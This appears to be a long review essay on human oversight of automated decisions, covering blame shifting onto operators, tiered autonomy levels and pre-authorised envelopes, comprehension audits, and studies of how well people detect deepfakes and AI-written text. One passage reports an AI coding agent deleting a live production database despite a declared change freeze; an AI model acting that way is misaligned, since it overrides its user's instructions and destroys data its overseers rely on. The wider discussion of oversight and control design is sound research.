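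A person can also refuse to go along with a decision or halt the system. Ghanem leaves the power to halt with people because the same fault or attack may have compromised every automated check in the loop. A reviewer who can't recognise a single synthetic face might still notice that the checker has approved the same face forty times. They might also refuse to apply a rule they think is unjust, which depends more on conscience than on skill at spotting errors. A supervisor who monitors the system and can stop it could do both without approving every item. Prior approval has a clearer advantage when a single wrong decision does irreversible harm, because a supervisor may notice only afterwards.

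### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a person to answer for decisions can be unfair to that person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame to protect the technology as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

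After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that clogged before the accident. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was disabled in self-driving mode. The driver may have been looking at her phone, so she may have been partly to blame. Elish questions whether anyone should have given her a job that required watching for long periods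 and then reacting at once.

Experiments suggest that people sometimes shift responsibility in this way even when they don't know who caused a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with no indication of which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, they gave a human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility if the other member was an AI than if it was another human, apparently because they thought the AI had less autonomy. They did so even when they imagined themselves as that human member.

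Other experiments are less consistent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites work by Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made a mistake. It also cites work by Franklin and colleagues, in which people blamed automated drivers more.

Elish herself gives a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The technicians could not see the fault, and the blame went to the manufacturer, partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation.

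A reviewer who does no better than chance is in much the same position as those technicians, but outsiders may not realise it. The bank's records show that an employee looked at an impostor's face and approved it, and it is easy to find flaws in a face once you know it is synthetic. The bank could protect the employee by publishing its reviewers' measured catch and false-alarm rates, but it would have to admit that the review achieves nothing.

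### Whether authority, time and information would help

Green goes further than Elish and argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He finds that most research suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies nonetheless make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use, and shift blame from the officials who chose the algorithms to the staff who operate them.

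Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed how officers had used it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated properly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had put the system into use.

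Defenders reply that such oversight was never serious, and that a reviewer needs real authority, enough time and good information. Green doubts these are enough. Many officials already have the authority to override algorithms, and their overrides tend to make the results worse. Explanations of an algorithm's output can lead people to trust it even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green wants agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm, but he doesn't conclude that governments should simply remove the human.

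Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. The first three together are enough to make someone morally responsible. It follows that a well-meaning reviewer who can't oversee effectively isn't morally responsible for the result either, so keeping one doesn't secure even the responsibility that defenders care about most.

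Time helps a reviewer stay attentive, but neither time nor authority gives them knowledge. A reviewer who does no better than chance can use more authority to overrule more of the machine's correct verdicts, and can use more time to look longer at a face without seeing anything wrong with it.

Better information could help, depending on where it comes from. If the bank shows its employee the detector's score, the employee can only follow it or override it blindly. But the employee could also ask the applicant to bring the original document to a branch, and the editor could ask a writer for earlier drafts. Reviewers may understand that kind of evidence well, and might then do better than chance. Such checks take much longer than a glance at two pictures, so the bank could probably do them only for some applicants. For the rest, the employee would still be guessing, and a bank that knows this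 can't fairly make the employee answer for the result.

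## The case for moving people from single decisions to rules, audits and appeals

If the employee who compares the faces can't fairly be held responsible for the result, the people who set the bank's rules can. They decided to check applicants by video, chose the detector, set the score at which it rejects people and decided how much money a new account can move in its first month. Those choices determine how many impostors get in and what each one costs, and the people who make them can use evidence the employee never sees, such as a year of fraud losses. People who hold the third position would therefore stop asking the employee to approve faces and put human effort into setting rules like these, and into audits and appeals.

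*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every action taken under them. Green wants governments to do the same with algorithms. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and get approval from the public or an elected body before using it. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the City Council's approval to use surveillance technology. If an approved algorithm harms people, the blame falls on the leaders who adopted it, and they have a harder time shifting it to a case worker.

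Rules also let people correct many items at once. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) describes two ways to respond when an AI agent writes bad code. Someone in the loop fixes the code itself, while someone on the loop changes the specifications, tests and instructions that the agent works from. The second fix improves all later work of that kind, but somebody still has to notice that the code was bad.

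### Levels, roles and criteria

Ghanem has worked out a detailed version of this position for building, defending and testing software. He defines five levels of autonomy and a rule that sets the highest level each kind of action may reach.

| Level | What the machine and people do | When an action may go this high |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person acts, perhaps using information from a machine | No condition |
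| L1, advisory | The machine proposes, and a person decides and acts | No good independent check exists, and the harm could be serious or attackers could interfere |
| L2, approved | The machine prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves | The harm could be serious or hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review |
| L3, bounded | The machine acts within preset limits, while a person can veto or halt it and audits a sample afterwards | There is no time for review, but the action is easy to undo or to check independently; or it misses only one condition for L4 |
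| L4, full | The machine acts, and people hear about it afterwards or not at all | The action is quick to undo automatically, can do little harm, has a good independent check and gives attackers little opening |

The rule uses five criteria. Consequence is how much harm a wrong action would do. Reversibility is whether, and how fast, someone can undo it. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Time-criticality is whether the decision must be made before a competent person could review it. Verifiability is whether a check exists that doesn't depend on the model that acted. A second language model counts only if somebody has measured how often it misses the first model's mistakes. Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker could shape the machine's input, or whether the action affects the checking system.

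Ghanem also separates three human roles. The operator performs or approves single actions, so a reviewer is an operator. The supervisor sets the detailed limits for L3, watches the machine work within them, audits samples and can stop the machine. The accountable owner decides which actions may reach L3 and L4, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome at every level, including L4, where nobody sees the action beforehand. The owner must not belong to the team that builds or runs the models.

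An operator needs the competence, information and time to judge the action. Ghanem writes that an operator without them "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". So a company can't satisfy the conditions for L2 by keeping a reviewer whose judgments are no better than chance. It has to find a better reviewer, make the action easier to undo, add an independent check or keep the machine from taking the action.

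### The pre-authorised envelope

Some decisions can't wait for a person. If an attacker is trying thousands of stolen passwords a minute, a company needs to block the source at once. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person approve a class of actions in advance, along with its limits, which he calls a pre-authorised envelope. Every action in the envelope must be reversible within a time that the organisation can tolerate. A block that expires by itself is one example. The machine takes these actions immediately, and people audit them later. It needs approval for anything outside the envelope, even when there is no time to get it. *Toward a Science of Intent* proposes a similar envelope, in which a system needs more confidence that it has permission as the possible harm grows.

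In 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a live production database after its user had declared a freeze on changes. A stored snapshot made it possible to recover the data. The vendor then separated development data from production data, made it easier to restore earlier versions and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These measures work even if the agent ignores an instruction, which is why Ghanem regards them as a minimum set of safeguards.

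Some programmers already reserve approval for actions that are hard to undo. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of instructions for running coding agents in loops and found a human approval step in 36% of them. Most of these steps came before actions that were destructive, affected live systems, spent money or reached outside parties. The study does not report how often the approvals catch anything.

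### Two actions compared

A company's security software may raise far more alerts than its staff can read. Ghanem would allow L4 for a machine that ranks them, because ranking changes nothing in the company's systems, although he wants people to audit the ranking for drift. This seems too generous, because an attacker who learns how the machine ranks alerts might push a real one to the bottom of the list, where nobody will read it. If that is possible, the action fails the condition about attackers, and the rule allows only L3, which makes audits compulsory.

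He puts changes to login code at L2. A mistake there could let strangers into every account. The company can restore the old code in minutes, but it can't recover data that someone has already copied. Tests can confirm that the right password works and a wrong one doesn't, but they can't cover every way around the login page. So an engineer approves each change, and a different kind of model gives a second opinion. The engineer first forms a view of the code without seeing the machine's reasons for it. This process depends on the engineer being able to recognise a dangerous change.

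The bank might not need such a person. If new accounts can't send large sums for the first month, the bank can close an impostor's account before losing much. It could then let the detector open accounts and have staff audit the results. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm counts as little. Ghanem leaves such thresholds to the accountable owner, so two banks could apply the same rule and reach different levels.

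His criteria also omit discretion, meaning judgment about someone's particular circumstances, which matters outside software. Green asks how much discretion a decision requires, and would leave decisions mainly to an algorithm only if they need little of it and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. Cutting off a family's benefits may be formally easy to reverse, but an official might still need to hear why the family missed a deadline.

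### Three functions that stay with people

Even where machines do all the checking, Ghanem reserves three functions for people.

People decide what the system should do, since machine checks can't catch a mistake in the specification. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program. The versions often failed together, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. The owner of a specification can also get it wrong, but Ghanem argues that the owner is entitled to decide what the system is for.

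A person also answers for the AI system, because current rules make people or organisations responsible for its risks. Ghanem accepts that a country could assign responsibility differently, in which case he would have to argue the point again.

Finally, people keep the power to stop the system in case an attack has compromised the automated checks. A separate automatic monitor could stop it instead, but somebody has to decide whether to trust the monitor and when it should act.

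None of these functions requires a person to approve individual actions. But the people who perform them need to understand the system, and they may lose that understanding when machines do most of the work.

### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to test whether people at companies that build advanced AI understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors work inside the company and choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. At short notice, they spend about ninety minutes questioning the people responsible for it. Those people must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without having an AI compose their answers. At least one of them must be able to answer questions on each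 important point. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since experts often don't know either.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fills the gap. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and the company withdraws the affected releases.

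In an invented example, a team runs a program that tests many versions of a model and promotes the best one. The team leader tells the auditors that the program excludes any test that ends early. In fact, it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed tests, so an unfinished test could win. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit, even though a colleague had reviewed every code change. In a second invented example, a team passes despite a flawed analysis because its members understand what they did and can discuss the flaw. The audit tests understanding rather than correctness, so a team could pass and still miss defects.

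Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that human review is weakening. They examined proposed code changes in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other changes.

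People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without traceable AI use, much as they had before. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share fell from about half to under 30%, although it was typically about 40% among repositories that were active throughout. Most changes still get a reviewer, but the reviewer writes less about each line.

Comments are a rough measure of attention. The line count includes automatically generated files, which few people would read closely, and reviewers may comment less on better code. The data also don't show how many defects reviewers caught. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures only as a guide to where auditors should look. They haven't yet tried the audits at a company. They estimate that a three-month trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time.

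### What auditors can check against

An auditor who looks at the same faces as the bank employee may also do no better than chance. Two people who are guessing will disagree about half the time, and nobody learns which of them was right, so a useful audit needs another way to establish the correct answer.

The bank can wait to see which accounts turn out to be fraudulent, although some impostors will never come to light. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends seeding errors into the reviewers' work. It also suggests having people judge past cases again with plenty of time, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch at normal speed. The slow method works for login code, but not for synthetic faces if people can't recognise them at any speed. Seeded errors work for both, because the tester already knows the right answers. The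 magazine could mix in stories it had commissioned from writers and from language models. But seeding measures performance only on the kinds of fake the tester thought to include.

Appeals provide another way to find wrong decisions. In two years, online platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users had appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). But many people never appeal. Private Medicare plans, which insure mainly older Americans, refused 4.1 million requests to pay for treatment in 2024, according to the American Hospital Association's summary *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals and won 80.7% of the appeals, which leaves about 3.6 million refusals that nobody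 reconsidered. Many of those may have been correct, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

Appeals also reveal only wrongful rejections. Honest applicants complain when a bank rejects them, but an impostor who has just received an account doesn't, so a bank that relied on appeals wouldn't learn what share of impostors it catches.

Auditors and appeal bodies also need records. The Appeals Centre complains in its *Transparency Report May 2026* that in most disputes over suspended accounts, platforms can't or won't provide the content that an independent reviewer needs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 systems that do scientific research automatically. Developers released the code for 83% of the systems, but released the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a result for only 38%.

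### Rare disasters and the limits of sampling

Random audits find common problems quickly but can easily miss rare ones. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's projects would fail a comprehension audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. By the same formula, a fault that affects one item in a thousand would require about 4,600, and a single such fault might cause a disaster.

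A dangerous AI agent can still have a good record. An agent that causes a disaster once in 1,000 actions on average has a 37% chance of completing its first 1,000 without one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, but 1,000 actions without a disaster wouldn't settle whether it is.

Defenders of the third position reply that the accountable owner should prohibit such actions, require approval for them or make them reversible, rather than leave them to sampling. This works only if the owner recognises the danger beforehand, so *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends that organisations record which actions they consider reversible and revisit the list as evidence comes in. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work once an agent has done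 something irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that approval can also fail, because a person who approves a general plan can't catch a wrong detail in one of the commands that carry it out.

Ghanem expects that when there are many actions to check, auditing a sample of actions taken within preset limits will catch more errors than approving each action. He presents this as a hypothesis, and would give it up if reviewers kept their catch rate as volume rose. It is hard to defend on catch rate alone, because a perfect auditor who checks 5% of the items finds only about 5% of the bad ones, and a tired reviewer who sees everything could easily catch more. Audits can do better only if each discovery leads to a change that prevents many similar errors. A reviewer who performs at chance is much easier to beat, because they reject good items at the same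 rate as bad ones.

Supervisors who never judge single items may also lose the skill to supervise. Reid and colleagues suggest setting aside a share of decisions for people to make themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI. Such practice would help the engineer who approves login code. But the bank employee can't recognise synthetic faces to begin with, so a supervisor there would do better to practise reading error rates and investigating fraud.

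## How well people detect faked media and AI-written text

The case for removing a reviewer depends on whether the reviewer does no better than chance. Studies of synthetic faces mostly support the assumption that the bank employee is guessing. People tend to do somewhat better than chance at detecting faked videos, at least older ones. Readers' accuracy at detecting AI-written text ranges from chance to nearly perfect, and the most accurate readers often write with AI themselves.

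### A meta-analysis of 56 papers

In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers in which 86,155 people tried to detect deepfakes, meaning AI-generated text, audio, images and video designed to seem real.

| Medium | Number of results | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
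| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% |

Every interval includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues conclude that detection was not significantly above chance. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, had called it "consistently at chance level". The published wording is safer, because only a narrow interval around 50% would show that people are at chance, and none of these is narrow. The audio interval, based on eight results, is so wide that the average listener could be much worse than chance or right five times in six. With so many participants, the intervals are probably wide because results varied between studies.

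The comparison with 50% is also doubtful. Diel and colleagues describe the 55.5% both as a detection rate and as accuracy. If it is accuracy over equal numbers of fake and real items, then 50% is the right benchmark. If it is the share of fakes that people caught, readers need the false-alarm rate to interpret it. Suppose people also recognise 68% of real items as real, which is plausible because people tend to take media for genuine. The false-alarm rate is then 32% and d' is about 0.6, which is weak but more than twice the 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for lie detection.

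Diel and colleagues also pooled d' values directly and found no significant difference from zero. This is the right measure, but they seem to have had only eight such values, since 67 of their 137 results were rates and 62 were odds ratios. If those eight vary as much as the audio results do, a true d' of 0.6 could easily fail to reach significance.

The odds ratios, which average 0.64, are harder to interpret. Diel and colleagues convert this average into a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, which would be worse than guessing and conflicts with the 55.5%. The ratio may instead compare people's success on fakes with their success on real items. Someone who is right about 55.5% of fakes and 68% of real items would have an odds ratio of 0.59, which is close to 0.64. If so, the ratio measures a tendency to answer "real", which people could have while still being able to tell fakes from real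 items.

The meta-analysis is good evidence that people are poor detectors on average, but much weaker evidence that they are guessing.

Some of the studies gave people help, such as training with feedback, an AI's opinion, or caricatures that exaggerate the flaws in a deepfake. With this help, detection reached 65.1% (interval 55.2% to 74.5%), and the help was especially useful for video. This average combines aids that help people notice more with aids that tell them the answer, and a person who copies a good detector's verdict will score well without noticing anything. Trials of feedback alone, such as *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) with 254 Czech speakers, are a better test of what people can learn to notice.

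### Synthetic faces

*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies in which 13,197 people judged still images of faces. People were right 56.1% of the time, significantly above chance, and did better on real faces than on fake ones. In experiments that tried to improve detection, accuracy was 62.2%.

This is only three percentage points above Diel and colleagues' figure for images of all kinds, but the two teams disagreed on whether people do better than chance. A three-point difference would hardly matter to a bank. For a reviewer with no bias toward either answer, 56.1% accuracy corresponds to a d' of about 0.3.

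The average also covers very different studies. One of the largest, *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared people with machines. In it, 2,203 undergraduates each rated 200 faces on a scale from fake to real. Half the faces were photographs and half came from StyleGAN2, an older image generator, and the researchers had removed generated faces with visible flaws. The students judged 31% of the generated faces and 33% of the real ones to be fake. A detector that looks for traces left by such generators correctly classified about 97% of each kind. A second detector, which relies on frequency patterns in the image, correctly classified about 79% of all the faces.

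The researchers also used the full rating scale to work out how often a student would rate a random real face as more real than a random fake. Guessing gives 50%, and the average student scored 53%. Individual scores ran from 31% to 92%. If every student had been guessing, the standard deviation of the scores would have been about 4 points, but it was 8. So some students could probably tell real faces from fakes. Others seem to have noticed a difference but judged the fakes to be more real, unless they mixed up the ends of the scale.

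None of the traits that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues measured, including analytical thinking and internet skills, predicted who would be good at detecting fake faces, so a bank would have to test people on faces to find capable reviewers. Hiring "super-recognisers", people who are good at recognising faces, would not help much, because they have only a slight advantage, according to PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces*. The study it describes also found that AI-generated faces are closer to the average human face than real ones are. Someone who expects a fake to look odd may therefore mistake real faces for fakes.

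The students took part for course credit, and rating 200 faces is dull, so inattention may have lowered their scores. But several earlier studies that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite also found that people were no better than chance at detecting generated faces, and the studies with better results found accuracy of only 60% to 65%.

### Video and voices

The ranking reversed when Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested video, with people outperforming the detectors. They showed 1,901 undergraduates 70 ten-second clips of someone talking, half of them manipulated, mainly by swapping in another person's face. The students did better than chance, catching 50% of the fakes and flagging 25% of the real clips. The better of two detectors performed at chance, catching 83% of the fakes but flagging 86% of the real clips.

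The researchers used only detectors that hadn't been trained on videos from this collection, because they wanted to see how existing tools handle unfamiliar material. Detectors built for these fakes would probably have done much better. The collection was published in 2020, and people might do worse on newer fakes. The experiment is a good reason not to trust a machine checker outside the conditions it was trained for, but it doesn't show that people have a lasting advantage on video.

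Students who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking did slightly better on the videos. Together, the measured traits, age, gender and whether the clip had sound explained about 10% of the differences between people.

*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies, most of them on video with sound, and considered only fakes that imitate a real person. When researchers asked directly whether an item was fake, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.4%. The 75.4% came from a test that showed the real and manipulated images side by side. Accuracy was 69.9% when people saw one image at a time, as a reviewer usually does.

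People detect fake videos made with some techniques much better than others. In one study in the review, they caught 91.3% of face swaps but only 52.6% of lip-synced videos, in which software changes the mouth movements to fit new words. They correctly judged 78.6% of the real videos to be real.

Eight of the 40 studies compared people with machines, and the results conflict. In Groh and colleagues' study, 82% of the people who judged at least ten videos did better than the detector that had won a contest with 2,116 entries. On a different set of videos, Chen and colleagues found that the best detector separated real from fake more reliably than people did. Somoray and colleagues stopped searching for studies in December 2023, so their review can't show how well people detect fakes from more recent video generators.

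Even with still images, people can be much worse at detecting fakes from a newer generator. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. In one, people caught 63.7% of AI-generated pictures of landscapes and buildings overall, but only 29% of those made with the generator FLUX.1-dev.

Listeners told real voices from fake ones better than chance in all three voice studies that Ramos found. In an earlier study of faked speech, *Warning*, listeners misjudged about a quarter of the clips. A detector trained on similar recordings separated real from fake perfectly, but detectors trained on other recordings did worse than chance because they often classified real speech as fake.

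### Ordinary readers

In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people read news items and marked on a slider whether a machine or a human had written each one. On average, they gave machine-written and human-written items almost the same rating. None of the six language models was significantly easier to spot than the others, and some were small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

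This is weak evidence because of the study's design. About 98% of the items were machine-written, so if readers saw every item equally often, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human writing. The newest model was GPT-4o, from 2024. The reported counts are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people who judged at least five items each would have made at least 5,270 judgments.

Loth and colleagues also found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, as readers increasingly chose "fake". Tired factory inspectors, by contrast, tend to let more items through. But fewer than a quarter of the readers judged more than 22 items, so the decline reflects only a minority of them.

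*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which a total of 4,600 participants judged whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions. They were right 50% to 52% of the time. It also cites evidence that poetry readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Readers who assume that the better poem is the human one will usually be wrong in such comparisons.

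Many of the studies that Ramos reviewed tested people whose job is to judge writing. Seventeen readers from a medical school's admissions committee correctly judged whether AI had written 56% of personal statements. Twenty experienced surgeons did so for 54% of research manuscripts in their own field. But the two people who rated applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

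In 17 of the 30 studies, the researchers doubted that people did better than chance, and in six they concluded that people did. Ramos's own calculations probably understate how many groups beat chance, because he based each confidence interval on the number of people and ignored how many items each person judged. By that method, a group of 20 reviewers would have to be right about 72% of the time to count as better than chance, even if each had judged hundreds of items.

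Some figures in the review also measure only the share of fakes people caught, not their overall accuracy. Twenty language instructors recognised only 28% of machine translations, but this doesn't show that they did worse than guessing. If they flagged human translations even less often, they could tell the two apart and were just reluctant to accuse anyone. Sixty-three German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones, so they flagged AI texts noticeably more often than human ones.

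### Readers who write with AI

Other readers are far more accurate. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge nonfiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. A language model wrote the other half, each with the same title and subtitle as one of the published articles, so that the topic would not reveal which were AI-written.

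In the first round, four readers who didn't use language models for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 51.7% of the human ones as AI. Five readers who often used them for writing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 4%. The first group rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average and the second at 4.4, so an organisation couldn't have picked the accurate readers just by asking how sure they were.

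The readers who were poor at spotting AI text took any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and expected people to write more correctly than machines. The good ones knew that people make more mistakes, and knew which words the models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed invented quotations in which every expert spoke the same way.

The five good readers then judged another 240 articles, which included paraphrased AI articles and others by newer or unfamiliar models. For the last round, Russell and colleagues paid the readers to list the clues they used, then told OpenAI's o1-Pro model to write articles that avoided those clues. The majority vote of the five still caught every one of these articles, while GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 46.7%. Over all 300 articles, the majority was wrong once.

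Individual readers were much less reliable than their combined vote. One reader, who took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, caught at least 86% of the AI articles in the first three rounds, but only 16.7% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles and none of its disguised ones. Another mistook 30% of the human articles for AI writing in one round. The vote worked well because the readers relied on different clues and so made different mistakes, as expected from the voting-weight theorem. A magazine with a single editor could not count on the same accuracy.

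The five readers were also a small, selected group. Russell and colleagues found one person who identified AI writing almost perfectly, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. None received training or feedback, and the study can't show whether working with language models taught them to recognise AI writing or whether people who already notice style well are more likely to work with these models.

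*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, provides some support. Its 19 participants judged texts in nine languages with an average accuracy of 87.6%. The researchers wanted to find the upper limit of human ability, so this isn't an estimate for the general public. Accuracy depended heavily on the material. In the 2025 version of the paper, it was close to 100% for Chinese student essays but low for Arabic tweets, perhaps because a tweet contains so little text.

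The language models in both studies are now old. Russell and colleagues used models from 2024, and Wang and colleagues probably did too, since the first version of their paper appeared in February 2025. Practised readers may have kept up by using newer models, or they may still be looking for words typical of models that few people still use. The case of the reader fooled by o1-Pro shows that a successful method can fail suddenly.

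Machine checkers have improved a lot. When Russell and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o whether an article was AI-written, it caught 6.7% of the disguised ones. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current models a similar question in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram, a purpose-built detector, caught the same share and flagged no human text. One author of the study works for Pangram's maker.

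Machines are also cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol, which performs about as well, costs $27 per 1,000 texts, while five readers would cost $10,000 at the $2 per text that Russell and colleagues paid each reader.

Desai and colleagues mention a case much like that of the magazine editor. In May 2026, people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine as naive. Desai and colleagues think it was only a few months early in asking. The accusations against the writer did not hold up.

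The models do worse when a person supplies the ideas and an AI writes or polishes the prose. On a smaller sample, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised AI prose in 81% of such texts. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as AI writing, because the benchmark includes texts in which an AI changed about 2% of the words. An editor who accepts only human-written work would have to decide whether such changes break that rule before any checker could enforce it.

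### Who is at chance

The table gives d' for some of the groups above, calculated from their average rates.

| People | Material | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Synthetic faces | 31% | 33% | −0.1 |
| Readers who don't write with AI | AI-written articles | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.1 |
| University lecturers | AI-written academic texts | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
| Students | Manipulated videos | 50% | 25% | 0.7 |
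| Viewers in one study | Lip-synced videos | 52.6% | 21.4% | 0.9 |
| Readers who often write with AI | AI-written articles | 92.7% | 4% | 3.2 |

Four of these groups have catch rates between 50% and 57%, but only the readers who don't write with AI are close to chance. The other three flag real items much less often than fakes, so it would be wrong to conclude from their catch rates that they are guessing.

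The students judging synthetic faces were strictly at chance, and a bank employee who sees only a photograph is probably no better unless a test has shown otherwise. Ordinary readers are also at or very near chance on short texts such as self-descriptions and poems. The second row of the table suggests the same is true for full articles, but it is based on only four people.

People in these studies were poor at detecting manipulated videos and faked voices, but they did better than chance. Most of the videos were made with older software, so the evidence doesn't justify assuming that a reviewer of current video is either weak or at chance. Readers who often write with AI are much better at detecting AI-written text. Removing them because "people can't detect AI text" would mean losing good checkers, although a machine may now do the same job for less.

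### What laboratory tests leave out

Researchers usually tell participants that some of the items are fake, a warning most people don't get in everyday life. Ramos cites a small experiment in which 21 women chatted with either a person or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know.

In a larger experiment, Molnar and his colleague Zhu showed more than 1,300 Americans AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology, as Molnar describes in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*. People who knew an AI had written a message thought less of it. Those who knew nothing about its origin assumed the sender had put in as much mental effort as a human writer would, according to PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday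 messages*.

Laboratory results may therefore overstate how well the general public detects fakes. This is less of a problem for reviewers in a verification loop, whose job is to be suspicious, but a reviewer who has seen only genuine applicants for a month may be less alert than a study participant who expects half the items to be fake.

Most experiments also remove context that people would normally use to judge an item. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues deliberately used strangers' faces. Somoray and colleagues report that people find it easier to detect a fake of someone they know, and give the example of an AI-generated image of Joe Biden in combat uniform. A viewer who found nothing wrong with the pixels could still doubt the image, because American presidents don't normally dress that way.

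Such knowledge gives reviewers more evidence, but it can also bias them. In one study in their review, people doubted videos in which a politician seemed to speak out of character, whether or not the videos were real. In another, people who thought Donald Trump or Barack Obama was dangerous were more likely to call real videos of that politician fake.

Outside the laboratory, people can also check a request through another channel. An employee who gets a video call from a manager asking for an urgent payment can hang up and ring the manager's usual number. If the manager knows nothing about the request, the employee has caught the fake without noticing anything wrong with the video. An experiment that allows only "real" or "fake" as answers can't measure this. A bank employee has no usual number for a new applicant, so this kind of check helps people who review strangers less than people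 who deal with colleagues.

Fakes are usually rarer in practice than in laboratory experiments, which makes a reviewer's flags less reliable. In the video experiment, where half the clips were fake, two thirds of the students' flags were correct. If a bank's employees did as well as the students on 1,000 video applications of which 10 were fake, they would flag 5 impostors and about 248 honest applicants, so only 2% of their flags would be correct.

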